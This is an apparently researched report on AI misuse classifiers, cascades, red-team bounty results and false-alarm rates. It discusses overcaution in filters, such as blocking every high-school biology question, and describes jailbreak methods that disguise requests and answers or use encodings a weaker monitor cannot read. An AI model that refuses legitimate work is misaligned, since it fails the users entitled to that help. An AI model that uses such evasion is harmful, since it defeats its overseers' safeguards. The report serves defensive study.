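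Researchers tested each filter by training a new model from scratch on the filtered text and measuring what it had learned. The small classifier worked about as well alone as with the list of names. Adding Sonnet made the results worse, and the model trained with that filter did slightly better on questions about hazardous knowledge than one trained without filtering.

The ranking on synthetic documents was therefore misleading. Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differ from the synthetic ones, and that the definition of harm may be too nuanced to convey in instructions alone. The synthetic test set may also have favoured Sonnet, because versions of Sonnet wrote both the harmful and the harmless documents.

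With the small classifier alone, accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. These are multiple-choice questions on which guessing gives 25%, so the model lost a third of its advantage over guessing:

$$1 - \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33.$$

Scores on ordinary science, coding and writing did not drop significantly. This is encouraging evidence that a small trained model can distinguish hazardous technical text from legitimate science, since an indiscriminate filter would have lowered the science scores. The result is less useful for estimating recall, because a training filter can miss many documents and still weaken what a model learns, while an output classifier fails if it misses one complete protocol.

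Da Cruz Filho and colleagues trained even smaller classifiers that run on an ordinary processor without a graphics card. They used distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a larger model's classifications. Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters, labelled about 97,000 prompts, and the team trained several small models on those labels. The table compares Llama Guard with two of the small models. The last column gives F1 on a separate balanced set for the category that combines weapons with violent acts.

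| Classifier | Parameters | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts wrongly flagged | Weapons and violence, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 73.6% | 4.8% | 77.5 |
| Small language model | 0.5 billion | 70.8% | 3.8% | 69.8 |
| DistilBERT, an encoder | 66 million | 77.1% | 10.3% | 70.3 |

The encoder took about 24 milliseconds per prompt on a desktop processor, and a compressed version of the small language model took about 128. Both small models scored at least seven points below Llama Guard in the category that includes weapons, although the overall detection rates suggest that a classifier can lose nearly all its parameters and still detect almost as many harmful prompts. The encoder also flagged more than twice as many harmless prompts, which accounts for part of its higher recall.

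A simple classifier based on word and letter patterns averaged an F1 of 52.9 across categories on the balanced set, slightly better than either small model. But it flagged 25.2% of the harmless prompts, many of which superficially resembled violations.

The larger guard missed about a quarter of the harmful prompts, so a small model trained on its verdicts also learns to pass some of those hazards. A host that wants to detect specialist content would do better to distil a classifier that already recognizes it.

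### Classifiers that reason over a written policy

A developer without enough labelled examples can instead use a classifier that reasons over a written policy. One example is OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which is openly available with 20 billion or 120 billion parameters. A host can change the policy without retraining the model, which is useful when a new hazard appears.

OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* compares both versions with the general models OpenAI built them from. The table gives F1 scores on two sets of ordinary moderation examples.

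| Model | OpenAI moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, 20 billion | 78.7 | 75.9 |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion | 82.9 | 79.3 |

The larger general model was slightly better on both sets, but the difference disappeared after training for the task. OpenAI's more capable GPT-5 scored 79.8 on the first set and 81.0 on the second, so greater general ability wasn't a consistent advantage either. A test that requires a model to apply several policies was much harder. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard had an accuracy of 46.3% on it, and GPT-5 had 43.2%.

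OpenAI's technical report states that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform its reasoning model, gpt-oss-safeguard, and that a dedicated classifier may be preferable for more complex risks. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's advice to use reasoning models in nuanced domains that small classifiers handle badly, but both can be right if the choice depends on the available examples. A host with a good synthetic training set for chemistry should probably train a classifier, while one facing a new hazard with only a page of rules could start with a reasoning model.

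Reasoning can also fail when a text requires an inference that the policy doesn't spell out. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tested the larger gpt-oss-safeguard on instructions to household robots that only imply a danger. One request to turn on a stove mentions that the cat likes to jump onto it when the family leaves the kitchen. The guard let through 69% of the episodes with one policy and 74% with another, even though the knowledge needed to infer the danger was common sense.

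In the same experiment, nearly all the guard's high scores were extremely close to 1, and the team's threshold was within a hundred-millionth of 1. Some verdicts changed from one run to the next. A provider would have trouble adjusting such a guard to catch a little more hazardous content in exchange for a few more false alarms.

*LPG* (2026) also reports that guards that write out their reasoning ran more than ten times slower than other guards. One way to reduce the delay is to train a model to do a compressed version of the reasoning in its internal states, without writing it down. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, trained a guard this way on the written analyses of a reasoning model. Their guard was 19.4 times faster when handling one request at a time, and it outperformed the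 original in most settings. Much of the benefit of reasoning may therefore come from training on it, though this result concerns general safety prompts, not expert protocols.

### What a cascade saves and what it misses

A provider can also reserve its expensive classifier for suspicious traffic. The two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues built to guard Claude Opus 4 has a second stage based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and a first stage that costs about a third as much. The first stage reads every exchange and escalates about 10% of them. If the first stage costs $c$ relative to the second and escalates a share $e$ of the traffic, the cost relative to running the second stage on everything is

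$$C = c + e = 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43.$$

This assumes that escalated exchanges are of average length. The first stage accounts for $0.33 / 0.43$, or about 77%, of the total, matching the figure Cunningham and colleagues report. Escalating fewer exchanges would save little, because the system would cost 0.33 even with no escalations. A cheaper first stage would save much more. In a later version, the team used a linear probe as the first stage, which costs almost nothing and escalates about 5.5% of traffic. The relative cost is then about 0.055, roughly an eighth of 0.43.

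The cascade with two text classifiers cost 5.4 times less than Anthropic's previous exchange classifier, but much of this saving came from improvements other than the cascade. The updated second-stage classifier was three times cheaper even on its own. Dividing 5.4 by 3 leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade, somewhat less than the 2.3 implied by the formula, because the published figures are approximate.

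A cascade also saves less for a host with specialist customers. If the same first stage escalates anything related to biology, and 60% of a host's traffic comes from biotechnology companies, the relative cost would be $0.33 + 0.60 = 0.93$. Above an escalation rate of 67%, the host would pay less by running the larger classifier on everything.

The more serious limitation is that a hazard missed by the first stage never reaches the second. If $R_1$ is the first stage's recall and $R_{2|1}$ is the share of escalated hazards that the second stage flags, the recall of the whole system is

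$$R = R_1 \times R_{2|1}.$$

For example, if the first stage escalates 960 of 1,000 hazardous exchanges and the second flags 95% of those, the system catches 912. Even a perfect second stage would catch only 960. A provider therefore sets a low threshold for the first stage and accepts many false alarms, since a false alarm there only triggers a second check. Cunningham and colleagues chose a threshold at which the first stage flagged the vast majority of examples from Anthropic's internal red-teaming.

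That calibration covers only the hazards that the testers included. With an unfamiliar hazard, the smaller classifier's lack of expertise can still limit a cascade, even if the second stage is very capable, because the larger classifier checks only the exchanges that the smaller one flags. For example, an obscure name for a restricted organism could pass the first stage even though the second would have recognized it.

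The loss is smaller if both classifiers tend to miss the same things. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of their two text classifiers were more alike than those of a text classifier and a probe. The second stage might therefore have missed many of the exchanges that the first stage misses. But this similarity also makes the second stage less useful for correcting the first.

The first stage's task matters as much as its size. Anthropic's first stage screens for jailbreak attempts, while OpenAI's only detects whether the content relates to biology. Recognizing a broad topic takes much less expertise than recognizing a dangerous protocol, so a small topic classifier can escalate an unfamiliar biological hazard without recognizing that it is dangerous. However, it also escalates ordinary biology.

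A provider could check for misses by sending a random sample of unflagged exchanges to the second stage. Sampling 1% of traffic would add only about 0.01 to the relative cost of 0.43. But when hazards are rare, the sample would almost never include a miss. In the earlier invented example, 100 of 10 million daily exchanges are hazardous. If the first stage missed four of them, a 1% sample would have about a 4% chance of including any of the four on a given day.

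## Tests by human red teams

Random samples of traffic almost never contain a rare miss, so providers also pay red-teamers to act as attackers and report what they get past the safeguards. A benchmark measures a classifier's average performance on texts written in advance. Red-teamers can reword a blocked request and try again, so their results show how hard it is to find a weakness. A classifier could catch 99% of a benchmark's hazardous items and still do badly in red-teaming, because an attacker can keep using any method that works.

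### Grading answers against an unguarded model

Getting past a filter does an attacker no good if the answer is useless. In both of Anthropic's red-teaming programs, language models therefore graded the answers against rubrics, the lists of key points that Sharma and colleagues took from a helpful-only model's answers. If an attacker's answer earns $s$ points and the helpful-only answers earn $\bar s$ on average, the answer counts as a success when

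$$\frac{s}{\bar s} \ge 0.5.$$

Suppose the question were how to bake sourdough bread, and the helpful-only answers averaged ten points. An answer with five points would pass. One answer might earn five points by naming flour, water, salt, a bowl and an oven, which most readers could have guessed. Another might earn the same score by giving the proportions, rising times and oven temperature, which a beginner needs. A one-line answer that gave only the temperature would fail, even if that was the one thing an experienced baker was missing.

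Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their grading can err in both directions. Requiring the full detail of an unguarded answer would exclude more vague answers, but also more short, useful ones.

### The 2025 program

Anthropic ran its first program through HackerOne, a company that organizes rewards for outsiders who report security flaws. From 800 applicants it invited 405, including university professors, experienced red-teamers and newcomers. An estimated 183 took an active part, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. Participants had to find one method that would get answers to ten CBRN questions, for up to $15,000 per report. Anthropic gave them help that a real attacker wouldn't get, by explaining how the system worked and, after a first submission, usually telling them which of their answers had passed.

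The published figure of over 3,000 hours is the low end of an estimate centered on 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Sharma and colleagues calculated the estimate from usage logs and participants' self-reported hours, which may have made it too high.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Nine reports answered more than six. When the answers had to match the unguarded model's detail, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports combined.

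Whether anyone found a universal jailbreak depends on the definition. Cunningham and colleagues later described a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions. The nine reports would meet that standard at the half-detail threshold. However, the most successful reports mostly relied on making the question sound innocent or on drawing out very long answers that scored points through volume. Sharma and colleagues believe many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest.

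Anthropic's accounts also differ. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that participants in a bug bounty on the first generation of classifiers found one universal jailbreak. The 2025 paper mentions one apparent success but attributes it to the software fault that let extra text through after a flag. The later account doesn't specify whether it counts that report or a jailbreak from another round of testing.

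Sharma and colleagues also estimated how much partial success would help someone attempting a long technical process. They assumed a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, based on the best participant's six answers out of ten. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is $0.6^{10} \approx 0.006$ for ten steps and about 0.00004 for twenty. The team presents its model as an illustration, and the assumption of independence is doubtful because a method that works on one question may well work on similar ones. This is why universal jailbreaks are the main concern.

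The program provides little evidence about small classifiers because it tested the early prototype, which was as large as the model it guarded and refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A filter this strict will stop many attacks simply because it blocks so much ordinary traffic too, and no provider could keep it in place for long.

### Smaller classifiers guarding larger models

Cunningham and colleagues' January 2026 tests are more relevant. They used classifiers smaller than the served model, with thresholds set for far fewer false alarms. Red-teamers had eight CBRN questions, and a serious failure was a single method that got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail the unguarded model gave.

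| System | Classifiers built from | Served model | Attempts | Serious failures | Failures per thousand attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Haiku 3.5 and a smaller model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Haiku 3.5 | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Haiku 4.5 and a model about a third of its size | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
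| Final system | Claude Haiku 4.5, plus a linear probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

These rates are low for small classifiers, but the differences between them are based on very few failures. If the exchange classifier were no better than the separate classifiers, a result at least this favorable to it would still occur about 25% of the time. Combining the three systems that read the prompt and answer together gives 8 failures in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000. Chance alone would produce a gap that large a little under 5% of the time. Even this calculation assumes the attempts are independent, although one person may send thousands of variations on the same idea.

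The number of attempts is an imperfect measure of red-teaming effort. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 114 attempts an hour, presumably using scripts for many of them. A script that tries many variations on a bad idea lowers the system's measured failure rate without making the system any safer.

The systems also differed in how long red-teamers took to find failures, though these times rely partly on the red-teamers' own estimates. For the separate classifiers, they found four methods of getting answers to all eight questions at half detail, after an average of 27 hours. They found one such method for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. The final system's only serious failure took 30 hours to find and didn't yield answers to all eight questions. In every other system, they found at least one serious failure in less than 30 hours.

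For the tests of the cascade and the final system, Anthropic also raised the maximum reward to $35,000, gave participants sample questions with their rubrics, and replaced four of the eight questions. The larger reward and extra information probably made these tests harder to pass, which counts in favor of the later systems.

No participant found a method that got the model guarded by the cascade to answer all eight questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers working outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The five failures in the table therefore show what the bounty participants managed, and a more skilled group could do better. If a bounty program turns up no universal jailbreak, its host still has no proof that none exists.

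### Why reading the prompt with the answer helps

"Keep it covered for a week and stir it every morning" could be advice about a sourdough starter or about something dangerous, depending on the question. Attackers can exploit this by telling the served model to disguise a hazardous answer as a harmless one. But the prompt must contain some instruction to produce the disguise, so a classifier that reads both the prompt and the answer has the information it needs to detect it.

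Reading both the prompt and the answer also helps when an attacker hides a request among harmless material. An input classifier has to find the request in the prompt, but an exchange classifier has another chance to detect it once the served model starts to answer, because the answer often reveals what the prompt was asking for. Cunningham and colleagues got these benefits without special training by using their ordinary input classifier to read the whole exchange.

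However, their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading the prompt. The classifier that read the answers in the older system was smaller than Haiku, while the exchange classifier was built on Haiku, which made the system about 50% more expensive. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the larger model. A fairer test would give the same small model the answer alone and then the answer with its prompt.

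### Missing expertise or disguise

The classifiers' known failures seem to result more from disguised content than from a lack of expertise. None of the successful attacks in 2025 used well-known jailbreaks that leave the harmful request explicit, though these work on models without classifiers. If the classifiers had failed to recognize the subject, participants could have asked their questions plainly. Both weaknesses that Cunningham and colleagues found in the older system also involved hiding the request or the answer.

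Attackers who disguise both the request and the answer get less accurate answers from the model. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on science questions from GPQA with two attacks of this kind. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with the first attack and 32.3% with the second. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would give 25%. The model kept about half of its advantage over guessing with the first attack and about 15% with the second. The difference between the attacks worries Cunningham and colleagues, who expect attackers to find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

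Sharma and colleagues ran a random tenth of the prompts from the 2025 program on other versions of the system. A helpful-only model gave a passing answer to only about 16% of them, probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to avoid the classifiers. With the served model's safety training, the figure was 14%. Adding the input classifier lowered it to 2%, and using both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%.

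Neither program was a good test of whether the classifiers lacked technical knowledge. Anthropic chose the questions, so they probably concerned hazards that its classifiers already covered. It selected the 2025 participants for their available time, red-teaming experience and ethical judgment, not for specialist knowledge of weapons-related science. Even a virologist would have had little room to look for obscure topics that the classifiers didn't recognize, because there were only eight or ten fixed questions. The 2025 questions also varied widely in difficulty. Only four reports answered the hardest one at half detail, while more than 30 answered the easiest. The classifiers may have been worse at recognizing some subjects, or some questions may have been easier to reword so that they seemed harmless.

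Cunningham and colleagues don't report showing their classifiers plain versions of the 21 serious failures, which would help to separate the two explanations.

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an attacker and a capable model may be able to converse in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand. A small classifier might know enough chemistry to recognize hazardous content in plain text but lack the general ability to read the disguised version. A larger classifier could help even if it knew no more chemistry.

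### How much effort safeguards now take to defeat

Specialists at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, test leading AI systems by attacking them. The institute's December 2025 report compares two systems released six months apart. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier system, and more than 7 hours to develop one for the later system. The institute credits several added protections, including classifiers like Anthropic's, so the improvement isn't evidence about classifiers alone. It found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested.

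Protection also varies by subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of the institute's red team, puts the time needed to break protections at about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute suggests that subjects with fewer legitimate uses may be easier to defend, and that some monitoring models cover only one kind of misuse. Even within one subject, some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. This looks more like a gap in coverage than a successfully disguised request, though the institute doesn't say whether a classifier was responsible.

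The institute measures whether a system complies, but cautions that compliance may not indicate risk, because the answer could be wrong or too difficult for a novice. It also expects a novice to need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack.

In 2026 the institute developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on all the malicious cyber requests in the test, including tasks in which the model acted over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

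The security company Penligent, summarizing OpenAI's documentation for the later GPT-5.6, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours. These jailbreaks apparently did not reduce the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks. If this second-hand account is right, providers cannot count on the loss of quality that Anthropic measured.

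Cheaper tests can give very different results. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, ran 1,500 combinations of publicly documented attacks against each of four leading models. The group counted a method as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Finding a universal method cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a search costing more than $14,200 found none. The GPT-5.6 result is compatible with the institute's findings because FAR.AI used only known techniques, while the institute's experts can develop new ones.

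Expert hours may also become a less useful measure as attackers automate their work. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

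## What deployed filters catch and what they wrongly block

Red-teamers measure how hard a filter is to defeat, but hardly anyone is trying to defeat it in the many ordinary exchanges it reads once deployed. Evidence about a deployed filter's mistakes comes from test sets, complaints and counts of what it flags. OpenAI's published documents include recall figures for biology, while Anthropic's recent posts deal mainly with false alarms.

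### OpenAI's biology monitors

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, could browse the web and run code for its users. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards for that level of risk as a precaution. A two-stage filter scanned all user messages, calls to outside tools and final answers. The fast first stage checked only whether a text concerned biology. For texts that did, a reasoning model placed the text in a taxonomy of biological content and determined whether the user could see it.

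The taxonomy has three main categories. Biological weaponization covers help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use. High-risk dual-use biology covers help that would meaningfully advance work on a self-replicating agent, even if the goal is a vaccine. Low-risk dual-use biology covers general explanations that wouldn't directly enable anyone to run an experiment. The reasoning model, which OpenAI calls a monitor, had to identify the weaponization and high-risk content.

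| Stage | Test set | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Text resembling production traffic, with synthetic labels | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Difficult cases labelled by biologists | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The topic classifier's 96% recall partly reflects OpenAI's decision to set the threshold to catch at least 95% of biology content. Multiplying it by the monitor's 84% recall gives about 80%, but this is a poor estimate for the whole cascade because the 96% covers all biology, and weapons-relevant biology may be easier or harder to recognize as biology than the average text. OpenAI also deliberately made the monitor's test hard by including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and borderline cases between high and low risk, so the monitor probably catches more than 84% of plainly worded hazardous answers.

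Those borderline cases make the test more informative about expertise than most red-teaming, because classifying them requires judging how much a text would help its reader, and biologists cross-checked the labels. The monitor missed about one item in six. OpenAI reports one figure for the jailbreaks and the borderline cases together, so it isn't clear how many misses came from disguise and how many from misjudging the biology.

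OpenAI doesn't rely on catching every answer. It expects an attacker to need help over weeks or months, which gives the monitor many chances. If misses were independent, three hazardous answers would all get through only about 0.4% of the time:

$$(1 - 0.838)^3 \approx 0.004.$$

Repeated attempts to get past a filter aren't independent, because a user who finds a wording that works will use it again. But they also leave evidence that account reviewers can use. When OpenAI ran two days of red-team traffic through its account review process, the process flagged every active red-teamer for human review, and staff banned them all. This was an easy test, since the red-teamers had spent those days trying to get hazardous answers.

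### From ChatGPT agent to GPT-6 Astra

By September 2026, the cascade covered chemistry and cybersecurity as well as biology. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the first stage now combines ordinary topic classifiers with activation classifiers, which read the served model's internal state. A flag from any of them sends the content to the reasoning monitor. Adding a classifier this way can't lower recall if the other thresholds stay the same, but it can cause more needless escalations. For higher-risk uses, activation classifiers also pause the answer while a separate check determines whether it can continue.

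The test set for Astra's monitors mixes borderline cases from production, conversations supplied by OpenAI's investigators and synthetic examples of behaviour that hadn't appeared in production. Experts in biology and cybersecurity validated the examples. The test measures both stages together, which avoids multiplying recall figures from different sets. OpenAI says the reasoning monitor performs comparably to GPT-5.5.

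SecureBio, a biosecurity group, independently tested the whole system with its own benchmark, BioTIER. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. The remaining 17.1% of requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse aren't all dangerous failures. In its earlier assessment of Sol, SecureBio noted that the non-refusals varied considerably in risk.

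The classifiers may account for only part of the increase. BioTIER counts an answer as a refusal if the served model gives nothing substantive, and Astra refuses more than Sol even with no monitors running. In OpenAI's tests of the served model alone, the share of safe responses rose from 94.3% to 99.8% on the most severe biology prompts and from 91.1% to 97.0% on dual-use ones. Refusals of harmless prompts doubled, from 1.1% to 2.2%.

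### Fable 5 and the giraffe question

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology requests. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company expected this to frustrate legitimate users but preferred it to delaying the release by weeks or months. When the classifier flags a request, a less capable Claude model answers instead.

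pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a backlash from AI researchers when it emerged that the model rerouted questions about biological and chemical research and cybersecurity. An outside test from the same month, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gives some idea of how often this happens. It put 15 exam questions from each of eight subjects to Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and counted how many the filter blocked.

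| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The blocked questions included one on how natural selection would affect a population of giraffes. The older Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, which suggests that the blocks came from Fable 5's classifiers and not from the test software. In this setup, the user got an error message instead of an answer from another model, and one such error could stop an entire automated session.

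With only 15 questions per subject, a gap as large as the one between high-school biology and virology would arise by chance about 10% of the time, so it is weak evidence that the filter is more likely to block elementary material. But 15 blocks out of 15 suggest a true block rate of at least about 78%. These blocks also match what Anthropic says it intended, so the test mostly measured Anthropic's policy rather than how well the classifier applies it.

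In August, Anthropic replaced the classifier. It rewrote the constitution to exempt harmless uses in detail, got feedback from experts inside and outside the company, generated new training data and retrained. In its own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Anthropic credits the new rules and data and doesn't mention using a larger classifier, so training examples seem to have made up for a shortage of expertise here too.

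The improvement mainly helps students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Fable 5 still hands over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic gives two examples of why legitimate and harmful work in these fields are hard to separate. Developers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on snake venom components that make blood pressure crash. More information about venom wouldn't enable a classifier to distinguish drug research from work intended to cause harm.

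The post gives no recall figure for either version of the classifier. Anthropic says it verified that the new version "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but without recall figures, readers can't tell how much detection, if any, the company gave up to lower the false-alarm rate.

### An exploit looks the same with or without permission

In cybersecurity, the missing information is often about the user. A penetration tester attacks a client's systems with the client's permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. The tester and a criminal could send word-for-word the same request. Let $x$ be the text of an exchange, and let $y = 1$ if the user has no permission to test the target. A classifier that reads only the text can at best learn

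$$p(y = 1 \mid x).$$

Suppose 1,000 people send the same request for a demonstration exploit, and 990 of them have permission. From the request alone, the best estimate of the probability that any given sender is an attacker is 0.01. The provider can either block everyone, including 990 defenders, or answer everyone, including ten attackers. A larger classifier might be more certain that the code works, but the provider would face the same choice.

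Anthropic initially set Fable 5's classifiers to block widely. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin", meaning that the classifiers also trigger on requests the company knows are probably harmless. This margin was much larger than at any previous launch. Within days, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards, getting the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone.

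Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one known technique, so it doesn't measure the classifier's overall recall. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It may not have prevented much harm, since every other model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, because the government had just restricted its product.

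Fable 5.1 followed in September. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Code users can expect around 60% fewer interventions per session from its cyber safeguards than from those on Fable 5. Part of this drop comes from a rule change that lets the public model look for vulnerabilities, so the drop overstates how much the classifier's accuracy improved.

The public model still passes three kinds of work to a weaker one: penetration testing, writing exploits and searching compiled programs for vulnerabilities. The blogger thezvi explains in *Claude Opus 5* that searching compiled programs is more commonly an offensive technique. People defending their own software usually have the source code. The filter thus treats a compiled file as weak evidence that the user is an attacker, and it will misclassify a defender who has to inspect a program bought from someone else.

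thezvi also reports that safety classifiers triggered on 5% of a benchmark called FrontierBench with Opus 5, down from 42%. Another benchmark shows roughly what such interventions cost. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0 the less restricted Mythos scored 60.9% while Fable scored 55.8%. The filter seems to have cost the public version about 8% of the tasks that the model could otherwise complete, although some of the gap could be chance.

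On textbook questions in the outside test of Fable 5, the classifiers blocked 11 of 15 about virology and none of 15 about computer security. The cyber classifiers apparently respond to operational work, such as code and instructions to attack something, while the early biology classifier responded to the subject itself.

### Verified access

When the text of a request isn't enough to tell attackers from defenders, providers can also check who the user is. If $v$ is the result of an identity check, the estimate becomes $p(y = 1 \mid x, v)$, which can differ between two people who send the same request. Suppose that, of the 1,000 people asking for an exploit, 800 of the 990 defenders and one of the ten attackers pass the check. If the provider answers only those who pass, it blocks nine of the ten attackers and refuses 190 defenders instead of all 990.

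OpenAI's program for cybersecurity has a tier called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI measured how often its models completed defensive tasks with ordinary access and with this tier:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, ordinary | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Cyber red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

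Both models also completed all the tasks of finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities when they had Daybreak Blue. The low figures for ordinary access show that an unverified professional can do little of the more aggressive defensive work with the public version. These figures measure the whole system, including the served model's own refusals, and reflect OpenAI's policy more than any failure to recognize the content.

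Verification loosens the filter without removing it. On a separate test of advanced cyber requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% even at the Daybreak Blue tier. OpenAI planned to allow advanced cybersecurity work for a group of testers before allowing it for that tier. Its parallel program for biology gives vetted organizations more help with dual-use work but still blocks the highest-risk categories. OpenAI also offers some models only to vetted users. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a biology model limited to trusted organizations, with access for qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners.

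In 2025, Anthropic gave some users models with no CBRN classifier restrictions on their output. It vetted these users by hand for organizational legitimacy, compliance with its policies and information security. Its newer Life Sciences Verification Program instead gives researchers a filter adjusted to professional work and keeps all other safeguards in place. A separate Cyber Verification Program offers reduced cyber safeguards for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists that model under both programs.

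Independent researchers and scientists in ineligible countries may still get the public filter even if they have the expertise and a legitimate purpose. When Mythos 5.1 came out, only a set of US organizations could use it, and the life sciences program had enrolled only its first participants. OpenAI lets individual security workers verify their identity, but its biology program is for organizations.

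Identity checks can also let through people they should stop. OpenAI's threat model includes attackers who take over a verified account, which is why individual members need extra account security to use Daybreak Blue. A scientist's credentials also don't establish what the work is for. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes requests that reached Claude through a platform serving many life scientists, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. The researchers Anthropic blocked had hidden the purpose of their work. Individual requests could look legitimate, and Anthropic acted on the overall pattern of use.

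### A low average and one unlucky profession

The lowest published false-alarm figures are consistent with the complaints, because a filter with a low average rate can still block some subjects much more often than others. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final CBRN system in shadow deployment, which scored real traffic without affecting users, and it flagged 0.05% of that traffic. That figure includes correct flags, so the false-positive rate must be slightly lower. The earlier system also had a low average, but it blocked chemistry conversations about nine times as often as general traffic.

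An average over all users gives a small profession almost no weight. If a profession accounts for a share $s$ of the traffic and has a flag rate $r$, and everyone else has a flag rate $r_0$, the overall rate is

$$f = s\,r + (1 - s)\,r_0.$$

Suppose that toxicologists send one exchange in 1,000 and that the filter flags 0.01% of everyone else's. An overall rate of 0.05% would then mean that it flagged

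$$r = \frac{0.0005 - 0.999 \times 0.0001}{0.001} \approx 0.40,$$

or 40% of the toxicologists' exchanges. If they sent only one exchange in 2,000, the filter could block every one of them and the overall rate could still be 0.05%. These shares are invented, and Cunningham and colleagues don't give the rate for any profession alongside their average.

A large overall improvement can also come mostly from common requests. Biology fallbacks on Fable 5 could fall by 85% because far more people ask about lab results than about toxin chemistry. A toxicologist whose requests the old classifier blocked may have noticed no difference. Anthropic describes the reduction as one for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine.

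The breadth of the rules matters as much as the classifier's accuracy. Anthropic published the 0.05% figure in January 2026. Five months later, it launched a model whose filter blocked every high-school biology question in the outside test, because the company had decided that a more capable model justified blocking a much larger part of biology. A false-alarm rate measured under one set of rules therefore can't be applied to another.

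Even a modest rate becomes a nuisance for someone who works in a flagged field all day. At the 4.7% with which Astra refused harmless BioTIER requests, a biologist who sent 50 similar requests in a week would have about a 91% chance of at least one refusal:

$$1 - (1 - 0.047)^{50} \approx 0.91.$$

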